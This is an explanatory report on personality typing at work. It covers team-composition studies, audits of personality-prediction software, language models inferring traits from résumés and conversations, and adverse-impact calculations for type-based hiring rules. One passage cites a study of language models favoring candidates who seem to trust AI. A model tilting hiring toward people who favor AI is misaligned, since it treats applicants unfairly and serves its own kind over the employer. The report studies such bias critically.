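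An earlier preprint, *Matching or Crashing?* (Lykourentzou, Antoniou and Naudet, 2015), gives more detail. Workers recruited from a crowdsourcing platform, where people do small paid tasks online, took a DISC test and each wrote an advertisement for an invented coffee drink. Teams of five then had five days to merge their members' ideas into one advertisement, using written comments in a shared document. Seven balanced and seven leader-heavy teams did this version of the task, so they are probably the same 14 teams as in the 2016 paper.

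An advertising professional scored the balanced teams' advertisements at an average of 24.7 out of 50 and the leader-heavy teams' at 14.3. The gap was smaller, 17.4 to 14, among other teams that had to choose one member's advertisement without changing it. Members of leader-heavy teams made sharper comments and spent longer arguing about procedure. Two of the three groups without a leader never reached a decision.

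The gap between 24.7 and 14.3 is large, but it compares a good mix with a deliberately poor one. An employer would want to know whether balanced teams beat the teams it would otherwise have formed, such as at random or by skill. The researchers tested neither, though they could have formed skill-based teams because every worker had already written an advertisement alone.

The researchers reply, in effect, that random teams would often be poor. Of the 295 workers who took the test, 43 percent were D's, so about 71 percent of randomly drawn five-person teams would include at least two D's. This is a fair point about that platform, but other workforces may have fewer D's. Random selection would also produce some balanced teams, so the gain over random assignment must be smaller than the gain the experiment measured.

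Balancing teams is also harder when everyone has to be placed on one. Not counting people with mixed styles, the 295 workers included about 126 D's but only 27 I's. Each balanced team has one D and one I, so the platform could have formed at most 27 such teams, with about 99 D's left over. The experimenters could leave those people out, but a company has to put them somewhere, and crowding them into other teams would create the leader-heavy groups that did badly. A company cares about the average result across all its teams, which the experiment did not measure.

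The sample was also small. With seven teams on each side, a study has a good chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least one and a half standard deviations, and any significant effect it does find is likely to be overestimated. The preprint also reports that 1,250 crowd workers preferred the balanced teams' advertisements, but they rated only about 25 advertisements, and adding raters does not make up for having so few teams. The team members were strangers who worked together online for a few days, so the results may not apply to colleagues who share an office for years.

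### Other tasks and other mixes

Antoniou, one of the same researchers, later tested DISC balance on students who already knew each other. *Compatibility of Small Team Personalities in Computer-Based Tasks* (2019) describes 12 teams, mostly of four or five, made up of 50 Greek undergraduates. Five teams were balanced and seven were not. The teams met face to face and had to work out what three pictured women had in common. Each was the first woman to achieve something, such as Valentina Tereshkova, the first woman in space.

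Balanced teams did not do better. Two of the five found the answer, compared with four of the seven imbalanced teams. They also took longer, averaging 14.6 minutes against 9.8, and their members were more bored. Antoniou suggests that they may have enjoyed talking to each other, though that does not fit well with their boredom. She also suggests that the students' familiarity with each other, or the nature of the task, may explain why the earlier result was not repeated. This puzzle had one right answer, whereas an advertisement can be better or worse in many ways.

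The difference in time is less certain than Antoniou suggests. Antoniou reports a Mann–Whitney U (a statistic for comparing two groups) of 142, but the maximum for five teams against seven is 35. The test must therefore have used students rather than teams, so it counted each team's time several times. With only 12 teams, the 4.8-minute gap is about 1.2 standard errors, which could easily be chance. The study gives no good reason to think that balance slows teams down, but it doesn't support balance either.

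Rules about introverts, such as the one that led to the INFP worker losing his client team, rest on the idea that a team should mix quiet and outgoing people. Müller, Röpke and colleagues tested this idea in *Investigating group formation* (2023) with 180 trainee teachers at a German university. An algorithm formed 60 groups of three. In half of the groups, members had similar extraversion scores, whether high, medium or low. In the other half, the scores differed as much as possible. The groups worked together for a term, and tutors marked four assignments.

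The researchers expected the mixed groups to do better, but the similar groups were more satisfied, by 0.3 to 0.4 points on a six-point scale. That result is borderline, because it was statistically significant in only one of the two models, and the other fitted the data slightly better. The groups did not differ reliably in how much time they invested or how well they performed. In the better-fitting model, their marks differed by 0.15 points, with a standard error of 1.6.

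This experiment is in some ways a better test of mixing than the DISC studies, because it had more groups, lasted longer and used trait scores instead of labels. It gives no reason to expect better work from a rule that spreads introverts across teams, though it also doesn't show that firms should put them together.

Openness may matter when pairs work under time pressure. In *How Personality and Communication Patterns Affect Online ad-hoc Teams Under Pressure*, Vinella, Odo and colleagues (2022) paired 120 crowd workers for a timed bomb-defusal task. Pairs did better when the less open partner still scored fairly high on openness. The researchers call the study exploratory and say others need to confirm the result. If it holds, it would support avoiding very low openness scores in a pair rather than matching types.

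### What the pooled studies show

Peeters, van Tuijl and colleagues (2006), in *Personality and Team Performance*, reduced the problem of small samples by pooling Big Five studies covering up to 527 teams. For each trait, they examined the team's average and how much its members differed. The table shows how both measures correlated with team performance, corrected for measurement error.

| Trait | Team average | Difference among members |
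|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 0.24 | −0.12 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.20 | −0.24 |
| Extraversion | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Emotional stability | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Openness | 0.03 | −0.01 |

Only the figures for agreeableness and conscientiousness are statistically significant. Teams did better when their members were agreeable and conscientious on average, and also when members were similar to each other on those traits. Differences in extraversion barely mattered, which is consistent with the German experiment.

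These results weigh against programs that aim for one of each type, because teams did better when their members were similar on the two traits that mattered. The benefit of a high average doesn't help much with assignment either. Moving a conscientious worker to another team raises that team's average but lowers the old team's, so rearranging the same staff gains nothing overall unless some teams matter more to the firm. An employer can raise the average across all its teams only by hiring or training people.

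A program could instead group people with similar conscientiousness, but then the least conscientious workers would end up on the same team. The pooled correlations do not show whether gains in the other teams would make up for that.

Average agreeableness and conscientiousness were much more strongly correlated with performance in professional teams (0.51 and 0.42) than in student teams (0.02 and 0). Peeters and colleagues could not tell whether this was because professionals stay together longer, do different work or depend on each other more. The studies mostly observed existing teams, with supervisors rating their performance. A supervisor who enjoys dealing with agreeable people may rate them generously, which would raise the correlation even if their work were no better.

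Bell (2007), in *Deep-level composition variables as predictors of team performance*, found a similar divide. Personality had a negligible relationship with team performance in laboratory studies. In workplace studies, a team's average conscientiousness and openness strongly predicted its performance, as did the agreeableness of its least agreeable member. Employers can therefore reasonably object that short experiments with students and online strangers miss effects that appear in real teams. But the workplace findings concern trait levels and do not show that a mix of types improves results.

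More recent pooled results are weaker. *The Relationship Between Team Diversity and Team Performance* (Wallrich, Opara and colleagues, 2024) combined 2,638 results from 615 reports in several languages. It covered diversity in demographic background, job-related experience and cognitive characteristics, a category that here includes personality, education and values. All three correlated positively with performance, but each correlation was below 0.1, accounting for less than 1 percent of the variation in team performance. The link was somewhat stronger for creative and complex tasks, though still below 0.1, which may partly explain why balance seemed to help with an advertisement and not with a puzzle.

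They also summarize a 2021 analysis by Triana and colleagues, which found that differences in personality, values and culture within teams had practically no relationship with performance (−0.01) and that diverse teams had slightly more conflict (0.14).

Supporters of a target mix could object that these analyses test whether more diversity is better, while a target mix assumes that some particular amount is best. A team might need one or two leaders and do worse with none or four. The leader-heavy and leaderless groups in the coffee experiment fit this pattern, and one of the studies that Peeters and colleagues pooled found that teams with a middling level of extraversion did best. A straight-line correlation could be near zero even if a middle level is best.

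There is little evidence for an optimal level, however. Of the 534 English-language reports in Wallrich and colleagues' analysis, 33 tested for a curved relationship, and only one properly checked whether performance rises and then falls. A firm that sets a target of one D per team has little research on whether one is the right number.

In *Deep-level team composition predicting team processes and effectiveness*, a pooled analysis, Qu (2024) found that team members' cognitive ability had the most robust relationship with team performance, while the Big Five had small positive relationships. Agreeableness, emotional stability and extraversion mattered more for how satisfied people were with their team. Qu concludes that composing teams for better performance is "often not practical" and suggests that organizations work on how existing teams communicate and coordinate.

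These pooled findings use trait scores or broader measures of diversity, and type labels would normally do worse. If the real effect of a good mix corresponds to a correlation of 0.1, an experiment would need about 400 teams in each condition to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. With two conditions and five people per team, that means about 4,000 workers, far more than any of the DISC experiments had.

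### Pairing people with AI agents

Large experiments are easier to run when one teammate is software. In *Personality pairing improves human–AI collaboration*, Ju and Aral (2025) paired 1,258 people with AI agents to make advertisements for a think tank. The study has since appeared in PNAS, according to Moore (2026) in *Journal Club*. The researchers measured each person's Big Five traits and randomly prompted each agent to show a high or low level of each trait. The largest effect came from pairing extraverted people with agents prompted to be conscientious, which lowered the quality of the advertisements by about 0.39 standard deviations. Some other pairings helped. For example, pairing extraverted people with extraverted agents improved the advertisements' text. No pairing had a reliable effect on how people rated the teamwork. Neither matching similar personalities nor combining different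 ones explained the pattern, and the researchers could not fully predict in advance which pairings would work. The study covered one task and one version of GPT-4o, used trait scores rather than type labels, and changed the agents' prompts rather than reassigning people, so it provides little evidence about whether a firm should group its human staff by type.

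## Audits of software that infers or acts on personality

Some software infers a personality profile from a résumé, a LinkedIn page, a photograph or a conversation instead of a questionnaire. This saves employers time, and applicants have no test answers to fake. But a profile can also count against people who never took a test and may not know the profile exists.

### What the software computes

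Crystal and Humantic AI have sold personality profiles to employers. Both predict DISC styles with machine learning, mainly from the text of résumés and LinkedIn pages. *An External Stability Audit Framework to Test the Validity of Personality Prediction* (Rhea, Markey and colleagues, 2022) reports that Crystal divided 100 percentage points among the four styles, while Humantic AI scored each style from 0 to 10 and added Big Five scores. Besides these trait scores, both products placed each candidate in one of several types. The publisher of DiSC, a leading commercial version of the questionnaire, does not recommend it for screening applicants.

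Crystal's *Personality API methodology* lists some of the signals behind its predictions. The company compares public information, such as job titles, skills and industries, with the results of hundreds of thousands of personality assessments. Each signal raises or lowers the likelihood of each style. "Nurse" counts 8.33 toward steadiness, "waitress" 8.54 toward influence and "underwriter" 10.03 toward conscientiousness. Crystal doesn't explain the units. Some figures look unreliable. The job title "publicist" and the skill "import/export" both count exactly 28.97 toward conscientiousness, which would be unlikely if each figure came from thousands of people.

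For hiring, Crystal also analyzes the job description, predicts an ideal personality for the role, and gives each candidate a Job Fit score for how closely they match it. This can easily become circular. If Crystal treats nurses as steady and also predicts that the ideal nurse is steady, a high score mostly repeats that the applicant has been a nurse. A nurse who retrains as a bookkeeper starts with a steadiness signal from her old career, however well she keeps books. Like the advice about air traffic controllers, the score reflects who is common in a job rather than who does it well.

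### Testing a tool from outside

Neither company publishes its training data or a full account of how it checked its predictions. An outsider can still test whether the predictions are stable, meaning that small, irrelevant changes to the input cause only small changes to the output. Similarly, someone who weighs a suitcase twice on the same scale and gets 15 and then 25 kilos can tell that at least one reading is wrong without knowing the true weight or how the scale works.

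The tester gives the software two versions of the same person's information, changing one thing that should not matter, and compares the scores. The correlation between the two sets of scores across many people is one measure of reliability. A low correlation is evidence against the tool even if personality is real and matters at work. A high correlation is much weaker evidence in the tool's favor, because a tool can be reliable without being valid.

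Rhea and colleagues mention a similar test by Hilke Schellmann, a reporter and one of the auditors. The automated phone-interview software she tested gave candidates scores for English competency even when they spoke only German or Chinese.

### The audit of Crystal and Humantic AI

Rhea and colleagues recruited 94 graduate students in computing, data science and engineering at New York University, of whom 92 gave LinkedIn addresses and 89 uploaded résumés. The researchers bought ordinary subscriptions to both products, for about $3,000 in total, and ran their tests from November 2020 to September 2021. They compared the scores for several versions of each résumé, such as a PDF, a plain text file, or a version with a LinkedIn link added.

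They set a minimum correlation of 0.90, which a standard textbook recommends for tests used to make decisions about individuals. The table gives each product's lowest and highest correlation across the traits it scored.

| What differed between the two scores | Crystal | Humantic AI |
|---|---|---|
| File format of the résumé | 0.82 to 0.92 | 0.98 to 1.00 |
| LinkedIn link added to the résumé | not tested | 0.08 to 0.69 |
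| Résumé or LinkedIn page | 0.23 to 0.53 | −0.31 to 0.30 |
| Same résumé, a month later | identical | 0.96 to 1.00 |
| LinkedIn page, 7 to 10 months later | 0.53 to 0.87 | 0.23 to 0.77 |

A minimum of 0.90 is strict enough that the official MBTI and the NEO-FFI would both fall below it on a retest. But people's answers can vary with their mood, whereas a résumé's content stays the same when it is saved in another format. Crystal gave two students steadiness scores of about 30 from plain text and about 60 from a PDF, and for two others the PDF roughly halved the score. Nobody in the sample scored between 40 and 50 on steadiness, so small changes in the input could move a person across that gap.

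The gap between résumé and LinkedIn scores is more serious. Crystal scored both on the same day and returned the same result whenever it got the same text, so neither time nor randomness explains the low correlations. If the scores roughly followed bell curves, only about 58 to 68 of every 100 people would land in the same half of a scale from both sources, compared with 50 by chance. If an employer scored some applicants from résumés and others from LinkedIn, then kept the 25 with the highest steadiness scores, the selection would depend partly on which source was used for each applicant.

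Both products ranked candidates from the two sources together, so the scores need to be comparable. Crystal could say the scores differ because a résumé and a LinkedIn page contain different information, but that would be a reasonable defense only if the company told employers not to compare them.

Humantic AI handled file formats well but had trouble with résumés that contained a LinkedIn link. In those cases it seems to have taken information from LinkedIn and often ignored the résumé. The researchers had scored the résumés with and without links about four months apart, so the product could have changed in between. A second comparison avoids this problem because Humantic AI scored the students' original résumés and their LinkedIn pages at the same time. For the 27 original résumés that contained no link, the correlations between the two sets of scores ranged from −0.31 to 0.30. With 27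 people each correlation is imprecise, but even the highest is unlikely to be above about 0.6 in a larger sample.

Scores also shifted for the group as a whole. Humantic AI's dominance and extraversion scores, for example, differed systematically between résumés and LinkedIn pages, which could have given applicants scored from one source an advantage over those scored from the other. The researchers found no such overall shift in Crystal's scores.

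Humantic AI also linked people's data to the wrong profiles. Once it had processed a document containing both an email address and a LinkedIn link, it returned that LinkedIn profile whenever the address appeared again. The researchers, using their own accounts, submitted a page that was blank except for such an address and got back a profile with a name, photograph and work history. One student had listed contact details for references, and the software linked a reference's email address to the student's LinkedIn page. An employer who later scored that reference as an applicant could have received the student's personality results. A résumé containing the words "sneaky" and "adversarial" also changed the score that the software gave the linked LinkedIn page. Humantic AI offered an opt-out form, but filling it in did not remove the profiles.

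### What the audit can show

The audit measured whether the scores were stable, not whether they were accurate. The students did not take a personality questionnaire, so the correlations don't show which of two conflicting scores was more accurate, or whether either was accurate at all. The researchers also left out the Job Fit and match scores and the written descriptions, which a recruiter may rely on more than the numbers. They had no data on who was hired or how well anyone worked.

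The students were also alike in field and age, and a narrow group can lower a correlation, as with range restriction in the performance studies. Rhea and colleagues deliberately chose similar people because employers also compare applicants with similar backgrounds. The correlations might be higher in a mixed pool of nurses, salespeople and programmers, but an employer filling one job rarely has such a pool.

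Rhea and colleagues conclude that neither product is a valid instrument for high-stakes decisions. That is justified as a judgment on whether employers should rely on them, but unstable scores could still predict something on average. Validity cannot exceed the square root of reliability, so a reliability of 0.23 allows a validity of up to 0.48, higher than Sackett and colleagues' estimate for any selection method. The companies would have to show that their scores predict something, and they had published no study linking the scores to job performance.

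Some laws require audits that compare selection rates between groups, but these audits would probably miss such faults, because even random scores would produce about equal rates.

### The two products since 2021

The results describe software that is now more than five years old, and both companies have changed what they say about their products. Crystal advertised 80 percent accuracy at the time of the audit and now gives a figure of about 85 percent, based on assessments by the people profiled and their peers, but it doesn't define a correct prediction. If a prediction counts as correct when someone reads their profile and agrees with it, the figure partly measures how easy the description is to agree with. Crystal now supplies its profiles directly to AI agents, so software can use a profile without a recruiter seeing it.

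Crystal still sells to employers. In *Elevate talent acquisition with personality data*, it promises recruiters a candidate's "personality fit on the fly". It also offers them DISC predictions in one click. Employers can also invite candidates to take a questionnaire, which avoids the problem of inferring personality, but general personality scores are still only weakly linked to work.

Humantic AI seems to have moved away from hiring. An older page, *Get instant DISC profile of the candidate*, offered to assess every candidate without a test and to profile existing employees. The company now sells "Buyer Intelligence" to sales teams, and its current home page does not mention hiring. The page still includes DISC profiles and a box where anyone can paste a LinkedIn address, so a recruiter could still look up an applicant.

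No later audit of either product appears to have been published, so it is unclear whether Crystal has fixed the file-format problem. An employer can check by submitting the same résumé in two formats.

### Language models that infer personality from text

Managers no longer need a specialist product to infer personality, because any chatbot will guess it from a résumé if asked. Several recent studies have compared such guesses with questionnaire results.

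*The Unbearable Darkness Of Being (In The Job Market)* (2026) is the audit closest to a hiring decision. Koizumi, Dhingra and Hasan collected résumés from 72 students, who also completed a 30-question Big Five test. After removing names and other personal details from the résumés, they asked three small language models to rate each student high or low on each trait. They split the students' test scores at the median, so guessing would be right about half the time.

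Across the models and traits, between 44 and 63 percent of the ratings were correct, but some of the models barely distinguished between people. The OpenAI model gpt-oss-20B rated all 72 students high on conscientiousness and low on neuroticism, so its 53 percent accuracy on conscientiousness is just the share of students who had scored high. Koizumi and colleagues point out that people write résumés to look organized and calm, so the text contains few signs of the opposite.

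The best result was gpt-oss-20B's 63 percent accuracy for extraversion, which fell to 44 percent after the researchers had another model tailor each résumé to a job advertisement, as many applicants now do. Between 31 and 39 percent of the extraversion ratings changed, depending on the model. Some of those changes might have happened anyway, because the models' settings allowed some randomness and the researchers do not report a second run on the unchanged résumés. All three models were small, so a stronger one might do better, but it would still be rating applicants from documents written to impress employers.

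Inferring personality from conversation does not work much better than inferring it from a résumé, even though conversation contains more about a person. Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025), in *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?*, used transcripts of interviews in which American adults talked about recent emotional and social experiences, along with questionnaire scores for the same 518 people. The strongest correlation between a model's score for a trait and the questionnaire was 0.25, for conscientiousness, and no other trait exceeded 0.15. Yet one model's trait scores agreed at 0.81 to 1.00 across three runs on the same transcripts, so it would pass most of a stability audit while barely measuring personality.

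The questionnaire in that study had only two questions per trait, so it was probably imprecise. If its reliability were as low as 0.50, correcting for that would raise the correlation from 0.25 to about 0.35. Other studies have found similar correlations. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026) summarizes one in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 inferred traits from Facebook posts with correlations of 0.29 to 0.33, and another in which ChatGPT-4 inferred them from written texts with correlations of about 0.25 to 0.40. *Mind Reading or Misreading?* (2025) tested GPT-4 and four smaller models on sorting writers into high and low on each trait, and none did better than the strongest systems from before language models.

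At a correlation of 0.40, the top of that range, the model and the questionnaire would put a person in the same half of a scale about 63 times in 100. The link to job performance is weaker still. Conscientiousness measured by questionnaire correlates with performance at 0.19. If an inferred score correlates with the questionnaire at 0.25 and has no other connection with performance, it would correlate with performance at 0.25 × 0.19, or about 0.05. An employer who used it to hire the better-scoring half of applicants would get 51 or 52 above-median performers per 100 hires, compared with 56 using the questionnaire and 50 choosing at random.

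Résumés contain relevant facts, such as years of experience, so a vendor could object that a score inferred from one might predict performance in ways a questionnaire misses. But an employer can read those facts directly, and turning them into a DISC style first would lose some of them.

### Guessing a four-letter type

Few studies test whether a model can recover someone's MBTI type. *From Post To Personality* (2025) presents a system that predicts types from social media posts and notes that an earlier neural network reached only 23 percent accuracy. *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (2026) compares types inferred from interviews with people's self-reported types. In one test, a model working from interview summaries got all four letters right for 9 of 26 people, and one of its two best guesses was right for 12.

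Nine in 26 is about 35 percent, well above the 6 to 9 percent expected by chance. It is not so far below the 51 percent of people who get the same code when they retake the official questionnaire, so some of the mismatches may come from the types themselves and not the model. With only 26 people, though, the true rate could plausibly be from about 16 to 53 percent. A staffing program that filled in missing types this way would probably give most workers a code that differs from their own by at least one letter.

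### Faces and video

The largest study here, *AI Personality Extraction from Faces* (Guenzel, Kogan and colleagues, 2025), used software to estimate the Big Five traits of 96,000 MBA graduates from their photographs and compared the estimates with LinkedIn career records. The estimates, called the "Photo Big 5", predicted school rank, pay, seniority and career advancement. Another version of the paper reports that the estimates are about as predictive as race, attractiveness and educational background. A summary of the research, *AI Prediction of Labor Outcomes*, suggests that firms could widely adopt the measure for hiring and promotion because it is available to every employer and harder to manipulate than a questionnaire.

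The study is far larger than any of the text studies, and it links the inferred traits to real careers. But pay and seniority, like the air traffic controllers' promotions, depend partly on other people's preferences, which may include how someone looks. If employers favor a certain kind of face, software that recognizes that kind of face will predict pay even if the face reveals nothing about personality or ability. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need work to be assessed by people who had never seen the workers, for example by measuring the error rate in a set of accounts. Researchers could also easily test whether the software infers the same traits from different photographs of the same person, since most people have several.

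There is less evidence on video-interview tools. Koizumi and colleagues summarize a study in which a language model analyzed transcripts of video interviews. The model predicted personality about as well as conventional assessments but was systematically biased on some traits. Because it analyzed transcripts, the result can't support products that score facial expressions or tone of voice. The result is also more favorable than the findings of Zhu and colleagues, perhaps because job interview questions are more directly about behavior at work.

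### Does a label change a model's recommendation?

Besides the risk of software inferring a type, a type already on file, such as the bookkeeper's INFP, could sway a language model that an employer asks for advice. Researchers could measure this effect by changing only the label in a candidate's file and checking whether the recommendation changes. There appears to be no published experiment of this kind, although several are similar.

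In *You Are Rejected!* (2025), researchers gave nine language models completed hiring questionnaires and asked them to act as human resources managers. None of the models rejected anyone, and two of them gave every candidate the same strong recommendation. A label can have little effect if a model recommends everyone, so an experiment would have to make the model choose among candidates. In *SOTOPIA-S4* (2025), simulated candidates with different personalities negotiated a job offer with an AI hiring manager. The more agreeable ones reached a deal more often, but they also behaved differently, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of a label. *Once Upon a Team* (2026) examined bias when language models put together software teams, using details such as pronouns and country.

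Researchers already test the effect of other candidate details by changing one and keeping the rest the same. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) compared 24,024 pairs of invented candidates who differed only in their names, which suggested that they were Black or white. *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance* (2026) took 566 real résumés and rewrote only the self-introduction, so that the candidate seemed either to trust AI or to be skeptical of it. Changing a personality-type label instead would show whether the label affects the result.

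A good audit could start with 1,000 real résumés, each matched to a suitable job. The researchers would make four copies of each résumé that differ in a single line. One copy would give the type as ISTJ, another would give it as INFP, and a third would omit the line. The fourth would give a star sign, to show whether the model reacts to any odd personal detail. The researchers would then ask the model to choose candidates for a fixed number of interviews, and run every copy more than once to measure how often its answer changes for identical input.

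Suppose a model screening for a bookkeeping job recommends 520 of 1,000 copies labeled ISTJ and 480 of 1,000 otherwise identical copies labeled INFP. If 100 people got different answers on their two copies, 70 in favor of ISTJ and 30 in favor of INFP, the gap would be 4 percentage points with a margin of error of about 2, which would be good evidence that the label affects the recommendation. Testing another copy with one extra year of experience would help show how large that effect is. If the label changed the recommendation as much as a year of bookkeeping did, the model would be giving it far more weight than the performance studies justify.

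Several details could spoil the result:

- A model may favor E types for sales and I types for accounting. Averaged over all jobs, the two effects could cancel out, so the researchers would have to report each job separately.
- If the model compares two résumés at a time, their order matters. *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions* cites a study in which ChatGPT favored the first résumé it processed, so each pair would have to run in both orders.
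- The wording of the request may matter. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026), which tested five models on 29,808 résumé versions, gave each model two roles, an ordinary recruiter and a senior expert, and cautions that results for one model may not apply to another.

The same design would work for staffing. If a manager's note reads "INFP, quiet in meetings", researchers could change the type label and leave the observation as it is. They could also test whether employers can remove any effect of the label by instructing the software to ignore personality types.

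## Group comparisons: who is screened out by a type rule?

Swapping labels on otherwise identical résumés would show whether a model reacts to a label. Which groups that reaction harms depends on how common each label is in each group. Three of the four MBTI letter pairs are split almost the same way among men and women, but thinking–feeling is not, so a rule that selects on thinking or feeling would turn away a larger share of one sex.

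### Thinking types among men and women

Schaubhut and colleagues report that 67.6 percent of the 1,686 men and 38.3 percent of the 1,892 women in the publisher's 2018 American sample were thinking types. Suppose a firm wants logical staff and its software keeps only thinking types. If 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply and resemble that sample, 676 men and 383 women pass. The impact ratio is 383/676, or 0.57. To reach the four-fifths threshold, 541 women would need to pass, 158 more than did.

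Many writers quote older figures, in which 56.5 percent of men and 24.5 percent of women are thinking types, a ratio of 0.43. These figures were correct for their time. The Illinois Community College Board reproduces the percentages for each type from the third edition of the MBTI manual, and the eight thinking types add up to exactly those totals. But that edition describes Form M, which the publisher has since replaced, so 0.57 is the better figure for people who take the MBTI now.

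The table compares these samples with others. Hammer and Mitchell (1996) gave the older Form G to 668 women and 599 men selected to match the American census. The British and European figures come from the *MBTI Step I European Data Supplement* (2011) by OPP, the questionnaire's European distributor. The figures for lawyers come from American research summarized in *Lawyers' Personality and Its Implications for Conflict Resolution and Mediation* (Cybulko, Gmurzyńska and Winiarska, 2025).

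| Sample | Men with a T | Women with a T | Impact ratio of a "T only" rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| American adults, Form G (1996) | 68.6% | 38.8% | 0.57 |
| American adults, Form M (1998) | 56.5% | 24.5% | 0.43 |
| American adults, current form (2018) | 67.6% | 38.3% | 0.57 |
| British adults (1996) | 64.8% | 29.6% | 0.46 |
| English-speaking European professionals and managers (2003–2008) | 85.4% | 63.0% | 0.74 |
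| American lawyers | 81% | 66% | 0.81 |

In all three national samples, the share of American men classified as thinking types (T) was about 30 percentage points higher than the share of women, but the ratio of the women's rate to the men's varied from 0.43 to 0.57. Form M classified fewer people of either sex as T, so the same gap produced a lower ratio. Among lawyers, the rule would just meet the four-fifths threshold, because most women who go into law are already thinking types. An employer therefore has to calculate its impact ratio from its own applicants rather than from national figures.

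Software can favor thinking types (T) without an explicit rule. In OPP's English-language sample, 67 percent of ordinary employees were thinking types, compared with 84 percent of senior executives. A model that scores applicants by how closely they resemble a firm's senior staff would probably learn to favor T, and so to favor men, even without data on anyone's sex.

Men and women differ much less on the other letters. In the 2018 American sample, 39.3 percent of men and 38.4 percent of women were extraverts, and 70.9 percent of men and 66.3 percent of women were sensing types. The manager who wanted J bookkeepers would pass 54.5 percent of women and 50.2 percent of men, so the ratio of men's pass rate to women's would be 0.92.

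Rules that name whole types can reintroduce the T–F gap between men and women. At American type frequencies, the Seoul café that asked for extraverts but barred ENTJs and ESFJs would pass 33.5 percent of men and 28.4 percent of women. The rate for women is lower because ESFJ is more than twice as common among them. The ratio, 0.85, is above the four-fifths threshold but below the 0.98 for extraversion alone. Korean frequencies may differ.

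### How a cut-off widens a gap

Researchers usually measure the gap between two groups by the standardized difference, d, which is the difference between their averages divided by the standard deviation within a group. A modest d can produce very unequal selection rates.

If scores follow a bell curve and the cut-off is the men's average, half of the men pass. If women average a quarter of a standard deviation lower, 40 percent of them pass. The ratio of the two pass rates is 0.80, the threshold in the four-fifths rule, even though the two curves almost coincide and sex accounts for only about 1.5 percent of the variation in scores.

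In general, if a share s of the higher-scoring group passes, the share of the other group that passes is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(s) − d)

where Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve below x and Φ⁻¹ reverses it. Dividing the result by s gives the impact ratio.

| Standardized difference | 90% of the higher group pass | 50% pass | 10% pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| 0.50 | 0.87 | 0.62 | 0.37 |
| 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.45 | 0.21 |

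*Decision Aids for Addressing the Validity-Adverse Impact Trade-Off* contains a fuller table of this kind. *Personnel Selection, Placement, and Classification*, a course outline that summarizes a 1994 paper by Sackett and Wilk, gives the same threshold of 0.25 when half of the majority group passes. By the formula, the threshold falls to about 0.12 when only a tenth pass, so a smaller gap breaks the rule when the employer is more selective.

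Solving the formula for the gap between men and women on thinking–feeling gives about 0.75 for the Americans and about 0.72 for the European professionals. Although the gaps are almost equal, the pass-rate ratios are 0.57 and 0.74, because many more of the professionals score on the thinking side. If an employer wanted feeling types from the professionals, 14.6 percent of men and 37.0 percent of women would pass, and the ratio would drop to 0.39.

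Storing the score instead of the letter doesn't solve this. If a firm hired only from the top of the T–F scale, with a cutoff that a tenth of men reach, its ratio would be about 0.21, far worse than if it hired by letter.

Murphy and Jacobs, in *Using effect size measures to reform the determination of adverse impact*, recommend that courts not treat a gap as evidence of adverse impact when d is small, even if the gap is statistically significant. This is sensible for large samples, where even a trivial gap becomes significant. It is less convincing when few people pass, because a small d can then produce a large relative difference in pass rates. If d is 0.25 and a tenth of men pass, a firm with equal numbers of male and female applicants takes 63 women for every 100 men.

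### Big Five gaps by sex, ethnicity and age

*Personality traits across countries* compares men and women in 22 countries. Women scored higher on neuroticism (d from 0.10 to 0.54) and agreeableness (0.22 to 0.68) in every country, and on openness in nearly all of them. The average differences in extraversion (0.06) and conscientiousness (0.04) were negligible.

A rule that admits applicants above the men's average for emotional stability would therefore have an impact ratio between about 0.59 and 0.92, depending on the country. For conscientiousness, the ratio would be about 0.97. Conscientiousness is the trait that best predicts performance, and it differs little between the sexes, which gives the bookkeeper's manager a second reason to measure it directly. The T–F gap of 0.75 is larger than the agreeableness gap in any of the 22 countries.

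The main evidence on ethnicity is American. *Group Differences in Personality* (Duehr, Foldes and Ones, 2008) pooled more than 700 results for five racial groups. Most gaps were negligible and unlikely to cause adverse impact, but some of the narrower scales within each trait showed moderate differences. The table lists some of the largest reliable gaps, taken from a blog summary of the study, *Adverse impact on personality and work sample tests* (2008). The last column applies the formula to a rule that passes half of the higher-scoring group.

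| Scale | Higher and lower group | d | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional stability | Black, Asian | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Extraversion | Black, Asian | 0.41 | 0.68 |
| Even temper | White, Asian | 0.38 | 0.70 |
| Sociability | Hispanic, Black | 0.30 | 0.76 |
| Self-esteem | Hispanic, White | 0.25 | 0.80 |

These are the extremes, and the typical gap is much smaller. Still, an American employer that screened for extraversion could violate the four-fifths rule for Asian applicants. According to *Group differences in personality* (2008), another summary of the same study, dominance scales also raise some concern for Asian applicants, so a rule that favors DISC's D style might do so too.

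Defenders of personality tests contrast them with cognitive ability tests, on which the course outline puts the gap between Black and white Americans at a full standard deviation. With a gap that size, if half of white applicants pass, about 16 percent of Black applicants do, a pass-rate ratio of 0.32. Work samples show smaller gaps, though sometimes only slightly smaller. The blog summary gives a pooled gap of 0.73 standard deviations (a ratio of 0.47), with gaps ranging from 0.21 for role-plays to about 0.75 for in-tray and technical exercises.

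The defenders are right about this advantage, which matters to an employer who wants a diverse staff. But a small gap between groups is useful only if the test also helps to choose good workers. For this reason, Sackett and colleagues' follow-up paper, *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, reports the gap between white and Black applicants for each selection method. Conscientiousness has a validity of 0.19, and the estimated validity of a J was about 0.08.

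The finding of small gaps also comes from trait scales and may not hold for type letters. In OPP's professional sample, Judging types made up 78.1 percent of 1,372 Black African respondents, 66.5 percent of 75,095 white British respondents and 65.7 percent of 7,546 white Irish respondents. Under a rule requiring J, every group would pass at more than 80 percent of the highest group's rate. A rule requiring P, which a manager might think suits creative work, would pass 21.9 percent of the Black African group and 34.3 percent of the white Irish group, a ratio of 0.64. The gap in percentage points is the same under either rule, but the ratio is lower when the rule requires the less common letter. The T–F pair shows the same pattern, with a ratio of 0.88 for a T rule and 0.63 for an F rule.

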